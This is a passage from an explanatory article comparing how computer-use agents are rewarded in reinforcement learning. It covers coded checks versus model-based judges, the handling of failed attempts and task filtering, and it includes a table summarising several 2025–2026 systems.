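Rule-based training can also waste attempts that developers have already paid to run. In He and colleagues' experiments, for example, the action-matching baseline couldn't use failed attempts. Their smaller agent initially succeeded on 27.5% of WebVoyager tasks. If its success rate was similar on the training tasks, the baseline discarded more than 70% of its first attempts. PRO-CUA, which can learn from failures, had more usable steps than the baseline throughout training.

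State checks waste less, because GRPO can learn from a failure if another attempt in the group succeeds. The remaining problem is tasks that the agent almost never completes. The Qwen-CUA team kept a task only if between one and seven of its eight trial attempts succeeded. The chance of keeping a task with success probability p is:

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

Training that compares outcomes within a group of attempts needs both successes and failures. With eight independent attempts, the chance of getting both is 99% for a task that the agent completes half the time, but only 8% for one that it completes 1% of the time. When every attempt fails, a step scorer could still find useful actions. NorthCUA avoids the need for step rewards by saving the software's state when an attempt reaches a verified milestone and starting later attempts from there. The successful attempts can become demonstrations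 for supervised training.

### What developers say they use

*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an older system that is the clearest example of combining rules with learned evaluators for reinforcement learning. Code scores the system's attempts at games, and a language model compares its answers to browsing questions with reference answers. General GUI tasks have neither coded checks nor reference answers, so UI-TARS-2 is trained further to judge its own attempts at them. This avoids the need for a separate judge, but if the model misunderstands an application, that could affect both the attempt and the verdict.

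Wan and colleagues report that OpenWebRL, a 2026 system for web agents, uses a model-based judge as its reward. Qwen-CUA's reinforcement learning instead takes its rewards from executable checks, as does the training described in *UI-Mate* (2026). In *UI-Mate*, as in CUA-Gym, each check must correctly score both the starting state and a finished example. *UI-Mate* then tests separately whether the check matches the instruction.

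NorthCUA uses a model-based evaluator to help select recorded attempts for supervised training. The evaluator rates efficiency and side effects as well as completion, so developers can reject attempts that succeed but would make poor examples. The later supervised stage and reinforcement learning both rely on executable checks.

| System | Reward in reinforcement learning | Other use of a model as evaluator |
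|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-2, September 2025 | Code for games, models for browsing and general GUI tasks | None described |
| CUA-Gym, May 2026 | Code | Screens the checks before training |
| OpenWebRL, June 2026 | Model | None described |
| Qwen-CUA, August 2026 | Code | None described |
| UI-Mate, August 2026 | Code | None described |
| NorthCUA, November 2026 | Code | Helps select attempts for supervised training |

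Two systems with step rewards are harder to classify as rule-based or learned. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Step-GUI Technical Report*, say their Calibrated Step Reward System drastically reduces annotation costs, but that doesn't settle whether code or a model decides each reward. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a series of checks on the action's format, its parameters, and whether the agent's reasoning is consistent with its action. The series stops at the first failure. Code can easily check the format, but judging the reasoning probably requires a model, in which case stopping early would avoid calling the model on badly formed actions.

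These reports suggest that developers are using learned evaluators alongside rules. Hu and colleagues also see a trend towards combined rewards, which they attribute to the conflict between reliability and scale. In reinforcement learning itself, code-based checks have if anything become more common since UI-TARS-2, probably because coding agents have made them much easier to write.

The sample is small and leaves out the leading closed models, such as Claude and GPT. Developers also have an incentive to train on executable checks because scripts score OSWorld, the benchmark on which developers compete. Using code for every reward also doesn't mean that code can score every useful task. Qwen-CUA also learned from human demonstrations of personal workflows and specialised work in design software such as Blender, where useful behaviour is hard to discover from a reward given only at the end.
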